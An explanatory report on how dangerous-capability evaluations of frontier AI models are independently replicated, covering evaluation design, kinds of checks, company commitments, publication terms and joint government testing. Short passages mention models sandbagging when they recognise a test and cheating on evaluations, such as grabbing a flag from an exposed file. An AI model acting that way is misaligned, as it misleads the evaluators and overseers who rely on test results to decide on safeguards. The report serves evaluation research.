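# Independent replication of dangerous-capability evaluations and the incentives to carry it out

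## What it means to replicate a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. The companies that develop the most capable models, called frontier models, run these evaluations before release. They publish the results in a model report, which many of them call a system card, and use them to argue that the model is safe enough to release. In a replication, a party independent of the original evaluator repeats the evaluation to see whether its result holds. Without replication, a mistake in the original evaluation can affect the release decision, and readers of the model report have little chance of spotting it.

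The tests focus on a few harms. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says that companies specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The report lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated offensive cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

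### From a threat to a release decision

Take an invented example. A developer wants to know whether its new model could help an attacker break into company networks.

Designing an evaluation starts with identifying the threat. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote before it took that name in February 2025, calls this step risk modelling. Evaluators trace a path from something the model can do, such as writing certain kinds of code, to a harm in the world, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They base the test on this path. For example, if the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them. Since nobody can safely try out large-scale harm, evaluators often need to use stand-in tasks and show that they are good substitutes.

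The developer in the example chooses 100 capture-the-flag tasks, a format that UK AISI uses extensively. In each task the designers hide a string of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. Other threats need other formats, such as written questions, conversations in which experts probe the model, or uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

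The model works on the tasks through a harness, which consists of prompts, tools, memory and control code. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that harnesses used to matter less because many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that has to explore a computer system over many steps depends heavily on its tools and on what happens when one fails.

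Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. UK AISI varies the prompts and settings, gives the model extra training on similar tasks, looks for ways around its refusals, and improves the harness. Even so, the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get near what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. A low score therefore reflects one level of effort, and more effort might raise it. But evaluators who tune a harness on the tasks they later score will overestimate the model, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

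A program can score a capture-the-flag task by comparing the model's string with the correct one. Open-ended answers need human experts or a second language model, which grades against a rubric that experts wrote. In the example, the model solves 20 of the 100 tasks.

The developer now compares that score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Suppose this developer decided beforehand that solving 25 tasks would meet the threshold. Real thresholds can be much less precise. One of the Forum's examples concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create and deploy weapons, and somebody has to decide which test scores correspond to that. UK AISI described fixing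 a full set of such correspondences in advance as a longer-term ambition.

The model scored 20, below the threshold of 25, so the developer releases it with its ordinary safeguards. If it had scored 25 or more, the developer would have had to add stronger safeguards, test whether they worked, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Who runs the tests

Developers' own teams typically do this work, and the companies pay for it. An organisation other than the developer that tests a model is a third-party evaluator. There are several sorts, with different paymasters:

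- **UK AISI** is a state body, and the British government funds it.
- **The US CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research, which leaves outsiders with no recent results of its own to replicate.
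- **METR**, a nonprofit known for testing how well models work autonomously, says that it takes no funding from frontier labs, as Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports.
- **Paid contractors** such as the defence and technology firm Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients, who pay the bill.

Developers also pay some of the organisations that test their models. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI adds that payment never depends on the results.

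Independence depends on more than funding. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their close personal and career ties to the companies they would be policing, while companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small. For a replication, the replicator must be independent of whoever ran the original test, which may not be the developer. If METR publishes a score and UK AISI repeats the test, that is a replication. A rival developer could also repeat the test. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, though Curi notes that some people think this unlikely because the labs compete so fiercely.

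### Ways to check a score of 20 out of 100

A second party that doubts the invented score can examine it in at least six ways, which differ in what they change and what they keep the same. A model snapshot is one fixed version of a model, which later updates may replace.

| Check | Model snapshot | Tasks | Harness and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis of logs | No new run | Original | Original run, scored afresh |
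| Direct re-run | Same | Same | Same |
| Reimplementation | Same | Same, or rebuilt from the written description | Rebuilt from the written description |
| Extension | A model the original did not cover | Same | Same |
| Different test of the same ability | Same | New | New |
| Methodology review | No new run | Read only | Read only |

In another version of the example, a bug makes the scoring program reject a correct flag if the model types a full stop after it. The model did so on eight tasks, so its true score is 28, which is above the threshold.

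Someone who re-analyses the logs, the step-by-step records of what the model did, would probably find those eight flags in an afternoon. They could also find the reverse problem, a "solved" task in which the model took the flag from a file that the designers had left accessible. This matters more than it used to because models have started to cheat more in evaluations, as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). But logs cover only the run that took place, so they cannot show how the model would have done with better tools or in another run.

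A direct re-run would not reveal the bug, because the second party would use the same scoring program. It would get about 20 again, and everyone would be more confident in a wrong number. A direct re-run can still reveal a misreported score, a server that failed during the original test, a setting that the write-up left out, or a result that was due to luck.

Chance could explain a rise from 20 to 25 tasks out of 100, depending on how consistently the model solves the same tasks. If it had a one-in-five chance of solving each task on every attempt, its total would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 tasks, and about 13 runs in 100 would reach 25 or more by chance. If it always solved the same 20 tasks and failed the other 80, its total would always be 20, and a second score of 25 would mean that something in the set-up had changed. Real models presumably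 fall somewhere between, and the total alone doesn't show where, so the second party should ask for task-by-task results.

Reimplementation is much more likely to catch the bug. A team that writes its own scoring program from the description is unlikely to make the same mistake about full stops, and it would get a score near 28. It would then have two scores and no immediate way to tell which is right, so it would still have to check the logs. Reimplementation also takes more labour and depends on a good description. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) points to work on predicting patient deaths in which the published text gave too little detail for another team to collect comparable data. Reimplementation also doesn't correct a badly designed test, since a team that rebuilds the test faithfully will reproduce its design flaws.

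An extension, which runs the same evaluation on a different model, is easy to mistake for a replication. If the second party runs the 100 tasks on another company's new model, finds that it solves 40, and publishes the comparison, the result is useful information about the new model. But nobody has checked the original score of 20, and the same bug may have lowered the new score too. An extension can provide only indirect evidence about the original score. For instance, if an older and plainly weaker model solved 30 tasks, that would suggest the original score was too low.

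The second party could use a different test of the same ability, such as a simulated company network that the model must penetrate from end to end, and discover that the 100 tasks were a poor sample of what attackers do. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Agreement between the two tests would be stronger evidence than a direct re-run could give, because tests built separately are less likely to share a flaw, but a disagreement would not show where the fault lies.

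In a methodology review, outsiders examine how a test was done and interpreted, without running it again. The reviewers would ask whether capture-the-flag tasks measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles, and whether 25 was a sensible threshold. They would not find the full stops unless they also read the logs or the code.

Most of these checks could still miss sandbagging, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. It could do the same in a direct re-run, or in a reimplementation that looks just as much like a test. The best clue may be in the model's written reasoning. Partly for this reason, OpenAI let several outside organisations see GPT-5's reasoning when they tested the model.

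Machine-learning researchers have their own names for some of these checks but often use them interchangeably. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour by main concern. "Reproducibility", in which a different team uses the original code and data, is closest to a direct re-run and accounted for 16.8% of the papers. "Replicability", in which a different team uses its own code or data, is closest to reimplementation and accounted for 15.8%. Only 4.0% concerned "adaptability", the use of the original code on new data, which roughly resembles extension. These percentages show what papers about rigour focus on, not how often researchers repeat experiments.

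Each check also needs something from the developer. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. Their lowest level is black-box access, where the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs and gets minimal information. The highest is white-box access to the model's internals, with comprehensive information. A direct re-run of the cyber test could be done with black-box access if the snapshot still existed, but it would also need the tasks and code, which are part of the test rather than the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks evaluators to disclose the system tested, the tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on validity. Those disclosures would be a fair start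 for a reimplementation, but a direct re-run needs the actual files.

### Replication in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) is the developers' most direct collective statement on the role of replication. It divides outside assessment into three functions. For confirmation, assessors examine how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. For robustness, they test the same safety claims with different methods, including attacks on a model's safeguards. For supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, with less focus on checking claims.

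The scheme puts replication testing under confirmation, along with methodology review and "holistic review", which examines the whole argument from test results to a safety conclusion. A different test of the same ability would go under robustness. Extension has no obvious place in the scheme, which makes sense because it concerns a different model from the one whose safety is at issue.

The Frontier Model Forum defines replication testing as rerunning key evaluations to confirm that the results are reproducible and accurate. Where risks are high and resources allow, assessors might repeat whole suites with identical prompts and scoring. More commonly, they select results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum gives the example of a developer that reports a model narrowly below the threshold for autonomous AI research. A score of 20 against a threshold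 of 25 would arguably also be close enough to justify replication.

The Forum adds that, in practice, replication often reveals errors in the original implementation, biased scoring, or surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. An exact repeat will miss some of these problems because it uses the same prompt wording and reproduces any bias in the scoring. The Forum's term seems to cover both direct re-runs and reimplementations, although they find different problems.

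The report also lists several limits. Comprehensive replication takes a lot of time and computing power. Assessors may need a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, down to exact prompts and scoring rubrics, and the Forum concedes that this is often difficult. Some techniques involve company secrets or infrastructure that a developer cannot securely share, and models do not give the same output every time. The report describes what member companies do or are considering, but it sets no standard and recommends replication "where feasible".

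The shortage of time has since worsened. Axios reported in July 2026 that outside testers sometimes got days instead of weeks, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. UK AISI had put a standard round of testing at one to two weeks and the most intensive at several weeks. An evaluator with a few days can hardly finish its own tests, let alone repeat the developer's.

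A developer may choose outside review instead of replication, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It then asked outsiders to review the methods and results "rather than repeat similar work", explaining that the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside major labs. The reviewers received records of the evaluation runs, and their comments led to changes in the procedure. This is a reasonable use of scarce expertise, but the Forum warns that methodology review cannot catch implementation errors that emerge only during testing. The gpt-oss reviewers could look for such errors only in the records they received.

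More recent arrangements give outsiders much deeper access, again mainly for purposes other than repetition. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model, shortly before release, come too late to catch dangers that arise during development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. In November 2026 Apollo, METR and two other organisations joined a pilot of this kind, which OpenAI describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the research group Transluce, describes its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as six weeks on site to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception. This is closer to methodology review than to replication, and it concerns how models behave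 more than what they can do. "Auditing" is broader still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification, much of which an auditor could do without rerunning any tests.

### Why the direction of an error matters

If the invented model is above the threshold but the developer reports it as below, the developer will release it without the safeguards its own policy requires. The harm falls mostly on people outside the company and may be impossible to undo. A false alarm delays the developer and leads to some unnecessary safeguards, and it leaves legitimate users, such as security staff who wanted help with defence, with a less useful product, but a later test can put an end to these problems.

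The difference affects how much doubt a developer should tolerate. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model has reached the threshold, *M* the loss from missing this, and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Adding the safeguards has the lower expected loss whenever *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above 5% is enough to justify adding them.

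A score of 20 may not bring the chance down that far. A model with a one-in-four chance of passing each task would average 25, but it would score 20 or less in about 15 runs out of 100. It would do so twice in a row only about 2 times in 100, so a direct re-run helps a good deal to guard against bad luck, though it does nothing to guard against the faulty scoring program.

False alarms are also more likely than false negatives to be rechecked. A company whose product is on hold has a strong incentive to recheck the result that caused the delay. UK AISI's procedure has a similar bias, because concerning or surprising results from quick automated tests trigger more intensive ones. The institute lists false negatives in the quick tests as an open problem. The Forum's advice to replicate results near a threshold only partly corrects this bias. If weak elicitation holds a model's score down to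 5 tasks out of 100, the model appears to be well below the threshold, and nobody will rerun the test unless someone finds the score surprising.

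## Company documents: what is promised, reported and permitted

A developer could guard against this bias by promising in its safety framework that outsiders will repeat its most important tests, regardless of the scores. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, looked for such promises in the frameworks of twelve companies and found very little.

### Promises in safety frameworks

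*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scores each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% for not mentioning a subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

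Several criteria concern outside checks. The "replication" criterion requires a company to have a process for outsiders to repeat its capability assessments or carry them out in its place. "Vetting" requires outsiders to review the company's testing methods, and "external audit" requires them to examine its risks, its controls or whether it follows its own framework.

| Company | Replication | Vetting of methods | External audit |
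|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The companies' median score from SaferAI for replication is 10%, and even this overstates how much replication they do, because SaferAI gives credit for outsourced tests as well as repeated ones. A company that hired a contractor to run its only test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could score well without anyone checking the contractor's result.

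Anthropic got the top score for promising to publish key materials about its evaluations and to ask outside experts for input. Publishing these materials makes replication easier, but Anthropic did not commit to having anyone reproduce or audit its results. OpenAI promised to work with independent evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Amazon uses outside red teams to probe its models for weaknesses, but it did not commit to having outsiders run or audit its benchmarks or uplift trials.

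G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, has the best score for external audit but scores nothing for replication. G42's auditors check every year whether it complies with the framework. They might confirm that G42 ran every test it had promised without noticing that a scoring program rejected correct answers. Anthropic's policy similarly limits its outside compliance reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

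All twelve companies got 0% on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. This matters for replication because a developer has much more reason to object to a replication that contradicts its score than to one that confirms it. If developers can withhold the contradictory ones, published replications will agree with the companies more often than replications in general do.

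SaferAI's scoring scheme gives companies little reason to improve their promises on replication. Replication makes up 15% of a group of criteria, which makes up 40% of one half of one quarter of the total score. A company that went from no promise to a perfect one would therefore gain only 0.75 percentage points.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored, and its current framework provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on leading developers from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. These outside reviews are a form of methodology review. But a framework only states a company's policy, which may differ from what the company does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model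 report, while other companies may do more than they have promised.

### What model reports leave out

Someone who wants to repeat a test without the developer's help has to start from the model report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. After consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, they settled on 28 items in six groups:

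- the threat that the test relates to, the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer
- the number and type of questions, and how people or programs graded the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods
- typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions
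- the performance of human experts, or some other comparison and the reason for choosing it
- the developer's conclusion and what would falsify it, a prediction about near-future performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreement about them

Some items are alternatives, so no single test needs all 28. A developer can withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

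McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a highly detailed report may not make replication possible, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, a private harness or private questions.

Three model reports from spring 2025 fell well short of the checklist. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers judged each item separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

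Of 23 items compared across the reports, 16 earned at least partial credit in at least one report, and 8 earned full credit. Scores for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI's test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 applicable items at least in part, but its set of long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

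None of the companies met the other seven items for any test. No report contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would falsify the developer's conclusion. The lack of elicitation details is probably the worst of these omissions for a replicator, because a second team that rebuilds the test and gets a different score cannot tell whether the developer made a mistake or the two teams put different amounts of effort into drawing out the model's ability.

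The o3 report shows how much a small detail of format can affect an evaluation's results. OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments, and had the models pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The nonprofit SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its final version, which had slightly different questions and a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling. Rerunning OpenAI's version would presumably have produced the same tie.

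Outsiders can find some flaws in an evaluation without rerunning it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons is rough, because the human experts had taken a harder version of the test. Outsiders could not do even this kind of check on Anthropic's 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, because the questions were private and the description was too vague to show whether they tested recall or planning.

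These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably worse. They are also a year and a half old. The checklist leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, which are harder to repeat than a benchmark.

In newer reports, replication is limited as much by what developers measure as by what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute summarised the evaluations that developers reported for their flagship models in spring 2026. Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public benchmark from METR, to test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could speed up AI research, and outsiders could repeat those tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 partly on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which nobody else has. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic ran task-based tests but based its decision on the rate at which its models' capabilities were rising and on the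 judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework. The officer drew on conversations with staff and observation of their research, and outsiders can dispute the resulting judgement but cannot replicate it.

### New tests by outsiders

The Index also contains the most recent survey of outside checking, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The survey covers one flagship model from each of nine companies and records whether the developer commissioned independent experts to verify its dangerous-capability evaluations or assess their quality. The entry for all nine is "Not Mentioned".

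The blank row is stronger evidence of scarcity than SaferAI's low scores because it concerns what companies did rather than what they promised, and its category is wide enough to include methodology review. But it covers only nine models, and OpenAI has commissioned a methodology review for a different one, gpt-oss. The expert panel that graded the companies concluded, slightly more cautiously, that "almost no company" obtains a truly independent review.

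Outside testing of other kinds is common among the leading developers:

- Anthropic gave UK AISI early versions of Claude Opus 4.7 for tests of cyber ability and alignment.
- OpenAI had GPT-5.5 tested by SecureBio, Apollo Research, the security firm Irregular, UK AISI and the American CAISI.
- Google DeepMind used Apollo Research and two other firms, Dreadnode and Vaultis.
- Meta named eight organisations that worked on its model Muse Spark.

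The other five companies named nobody, and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release.

Most of the outside testing was new work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability on capture-the-flag tasks, known software flaws and 15 of its own simulated networks. Irregular used its own suite of challenges, and UK AISI used its own tasks and simulated networks. None of the outside testers set out to check OpenAI's scores on its own tests.

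Companies deliberately commission the work in this form. OpenAI divides its collaborations with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and sessions in which subject experts probe the model, and does not list repeating its own tests as a category. It describes the independent evaluations as open-ended testing in which outside teams "apply their own methods".

That choice is reasonable because testers with a few weeks and special expertise may well learn more from a new test than from an old one, and a model that behaves safely on the developer's tasks may fail on theirs. Sometimes the work overlaps anyway, as when SecureBio ran its virology test on models that OpenAI had already tested on an earlier version of the test. But such overlap depends on two organisations happening to choose the same benchmark, and it is least likely for the private tests that outsiders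 cannot check any other way.

### Replications that leave no public record

Documents can establish that published replication is rare. They are much weaker evidence about what happens in private.

At least one developer has repeated other people's work. According to the late-2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index, outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their early findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it could reproduce them and compare them with its own. This counts as replication because Anthropic had not run the original tests, although the findings concerned misaligned behaviour more than dangerous capabilities. Replication of the developer's tests by outsiders would be more useful, since the public has more need of someone to check the developer's own reassuring results.

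Governments may hold further examples of replication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, and mentioned some of the testing by UK AISI and CAISI. That testing could include re-runs of OpenAI's own evaluations. Companies may also ask a second internal team to repeat an important test, which could catch a faulty scoring program, though the team would not be independent of the company's interests.

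Private checks like these can improve a release decision, but they are of little use to outside readers, who cannot learn how many took place or how often the second result differed from the first.

### What testers may publish

A replicator who works with a developer before a model's release usually needs the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. These allow testers to use their results in research and academic publications if the use is non-commercial, the testers disclose none of OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

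The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models and everything they output, including the tester's own results. Versions and snapshots count as models, so results from an early snapshot may stay confidential after the final version comes out. Under the terms in another excerpt, most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the publicly available version.

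Suppose a tester under the stricter terms repeats the 100-task cyber evaluation before release and gets 28 where the developer got 20. The tester needs the developer's written approval to publish the discrepancy. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after such a review. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

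OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run independently on a released model, so a tester could wait until then. But the results would come too late to inform the release decision, and the public version may be a poor substitute for the one originally tested. Developers often measure dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. The public version may refuse the same tasks, in which case a low score would reflect its safeguards more than its abilities.

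Other developers also keep some control. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after it reviews and possibly redacts their work. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what outside testers found and has the final say over the text. Z.ai described the most liberal terms in the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 edition, with unlimited queries and no approval needed after release, but its next flagship model had no outside testing before release.

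Access is also short. For their spring 2026 models, the longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave any tester before release was between two and three weeks, with a cap on queries. Google DeepMind had earlier allowed one tester three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team with three weeks and a limited number of queries has to choose between running its own test, which will carry its name, and repeating the developer's.

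On paper, OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results removes the most direct financial incentive to please the company, but testers may still want another contract. When the Future of Life Institute asked which of its testers had no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependence on it, OpenAI listed only UK AISI, CAISI and METR. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio appear on its list of testers without governance ties, but on neither of those two. A firm in that position risks losing future work if its replication embarrasses a client.

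### Safe harbours and shared secrets

Researchers without a contract avoid the approval clause but must use the model under its public terms. Those terms generally forbid trying to get help with weapons or hacking, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation requires. An automated monitor may classify a researcher who repeats 100 hacking tasks as a hacker.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made the best-known proposal for dealing with this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argue that the threat of account suspension or legal action deters independent safety research, and that companies' own access programmes are no replacement because the companies choose who takes part. They ask developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and to protect researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour).

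Attackers could pose as researchers to claim the protection of a safe harbour. Vetting by universities or other trusted bodies would reduce that risk, but researchers would again need a gatekeeper's approval. A more basic limit for replication is that a safe harbour would protect someone who tests the public model but would not give them the helpful-only version, the original snapshot or the developer's private tasks.

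Replicators would need wider access to developers' materials. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for some of this. It says that signatories should give outside evaluators, among other things, the model versions with the fewest safeguards, the test sets and past evaluation results. With the harness and scoring code as well, a replicator would have nearly everything needed. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose would let a developer reserve the most sensitive material for the checks that need it.

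Developers worry that sharing information could expose model weights, unreleased products and details that could help someone build a weapon. Evaluators worry that their questions will leak into training data, after which a high score might show only that the model had seen the answers. The usual safeguard for evaluators is zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the prompts and responses. Google DeepMind says it does not log or keep them unless the tester agrees to share them, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible.

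On the developer's side, the vouching system in McCaslin and colleagues' standard could be adapted to replication. A government institute could repeat a sensitive test and publish only the model version, the two scores and whether they agreed within the expected range. This would show readers that the institute had checked the result without revealing the questions. If neither party trusts the other, engineers could in principle run the private model and the private questions together in a sealed computing environment that releases only the agreed results. This would protect both the model and the questions, but faults in the questions or the scoring would be harder to find because nobody could freely read the logs.

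### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI chose outside review over replication for gpt-oss. The model is a useful test of how much these restrictions matter, because anyone can now download and retrain it. The question before release was whether a malicious user could bring it to the "High" capability threshold for biological or cyber risk. A wrong answer would have been hard to correct, since nobody can recall downloaded weights.

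OpenAI spent several weeks on the review. It published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can see where it disagreed with the reviewers. Few other outside checks on a developer's evaluations have such a clear public record.

OpenAI thought that few outside teams could run such experiments. It believed a team with fewer resources would probably not have reached the worst case, so the team's results would have been little guide to what a capable attacker could do. That is a fair objection to a replication with limited resources. A weaker team's failure to make the model dangerous could even have falsely reassured people.

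The argument is less convincing against a partial replication. A second team could have repeated one of the training runs, or rerun only the final tests on OpenAI's fine-tuned model. Either would have cost much less than the whole experiment and could have exposed errors that the records did not show. OpenAI does not say whether it considered these options. It hopes to use methodology review in other cases where access or infrastructure makes outside testing impractical. Some of the most expensive evaluations would then have no second measurement.

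Once the weights were public, nobody needed OpenAI's approval to try to repeat the experiment. A replicator would still have had to pay for the computing, work out the details of the training and find people with the skills to do it.

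## Cases in which a second party re-ran an evaluation

Models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss, are the easiest to test again, because the developer cannot withdraw the original snapshot. Government institutes have used such models to find out how closely several teams' results agree when they run the same test. Most other attempts to re-check a capability claim have changed the model, the tasks or both. Cases like these can show that two scores differ and, if the parties share enough detail, why, but not how common such gaps are, because people publish striking discrepancies much more readily than confirmations.

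### Government institutes run the same tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. They did so to learn how to test jointly, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, and were not checking a developer's claim.

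| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text. Neither measures a dangerous capability, and the institutes knew that good models already scored near the top on both. But every team used the same model and questions, so any difference in results had to come from chance or from how each team set up the test.

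The Singapore institute's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American institute's, although both had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how the program extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limit on how long the model could reason. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the set-up.

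The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. If the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points are standard errors, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance or a small remaining difference in method.

The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because of prompting, not a bug. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. As a result, the model scored 9.4 points higher in the American team's test than in the British team's. Each of the three scores correctly measures the model's performance under one level of elicitation. But if this had been a dangerous-capability evaluation with a threshold of 80, one government would have reported the model as above the threshold and two would have reported it as below.

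Public bodies did this work, and it helped them develop procedures more than it produced findings. It led them to discuss registering methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results. It also gave the network something to present at its first meeting, in San Francisco that November.

The network's third exercise came closer to testing dangerous capabilities. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) dates it to July 2025. Teams from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the shared baseline: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls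 how random a model's output is). The teams then varied the settings to see which ones affected the scores.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the results without naming the models. With the standard prompt, "Model E" solved an average of 67.5% of Intercode tasks and "Model F" solved 56.5%. On the harder Cybench, they solved 10.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit barely helped.

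The repeated attempts are more informative for anyone planning a re-run. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. Real models therefore seem to fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving the same tasks. A second team that tried each task only once could get a noticeably different total even if it made no mistakes.

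The two published accounts of this exercise contradict each other. According to UK AISI's summary, Model F's accuracy fell as temperature rose, while Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report the reverse, which they attribute to other sampling settings that limited Model F's randomness. Their full report is probably right, and the summary probably has the labels swapped. Outsiders can't check this by running the models because they don't know which ones were used.

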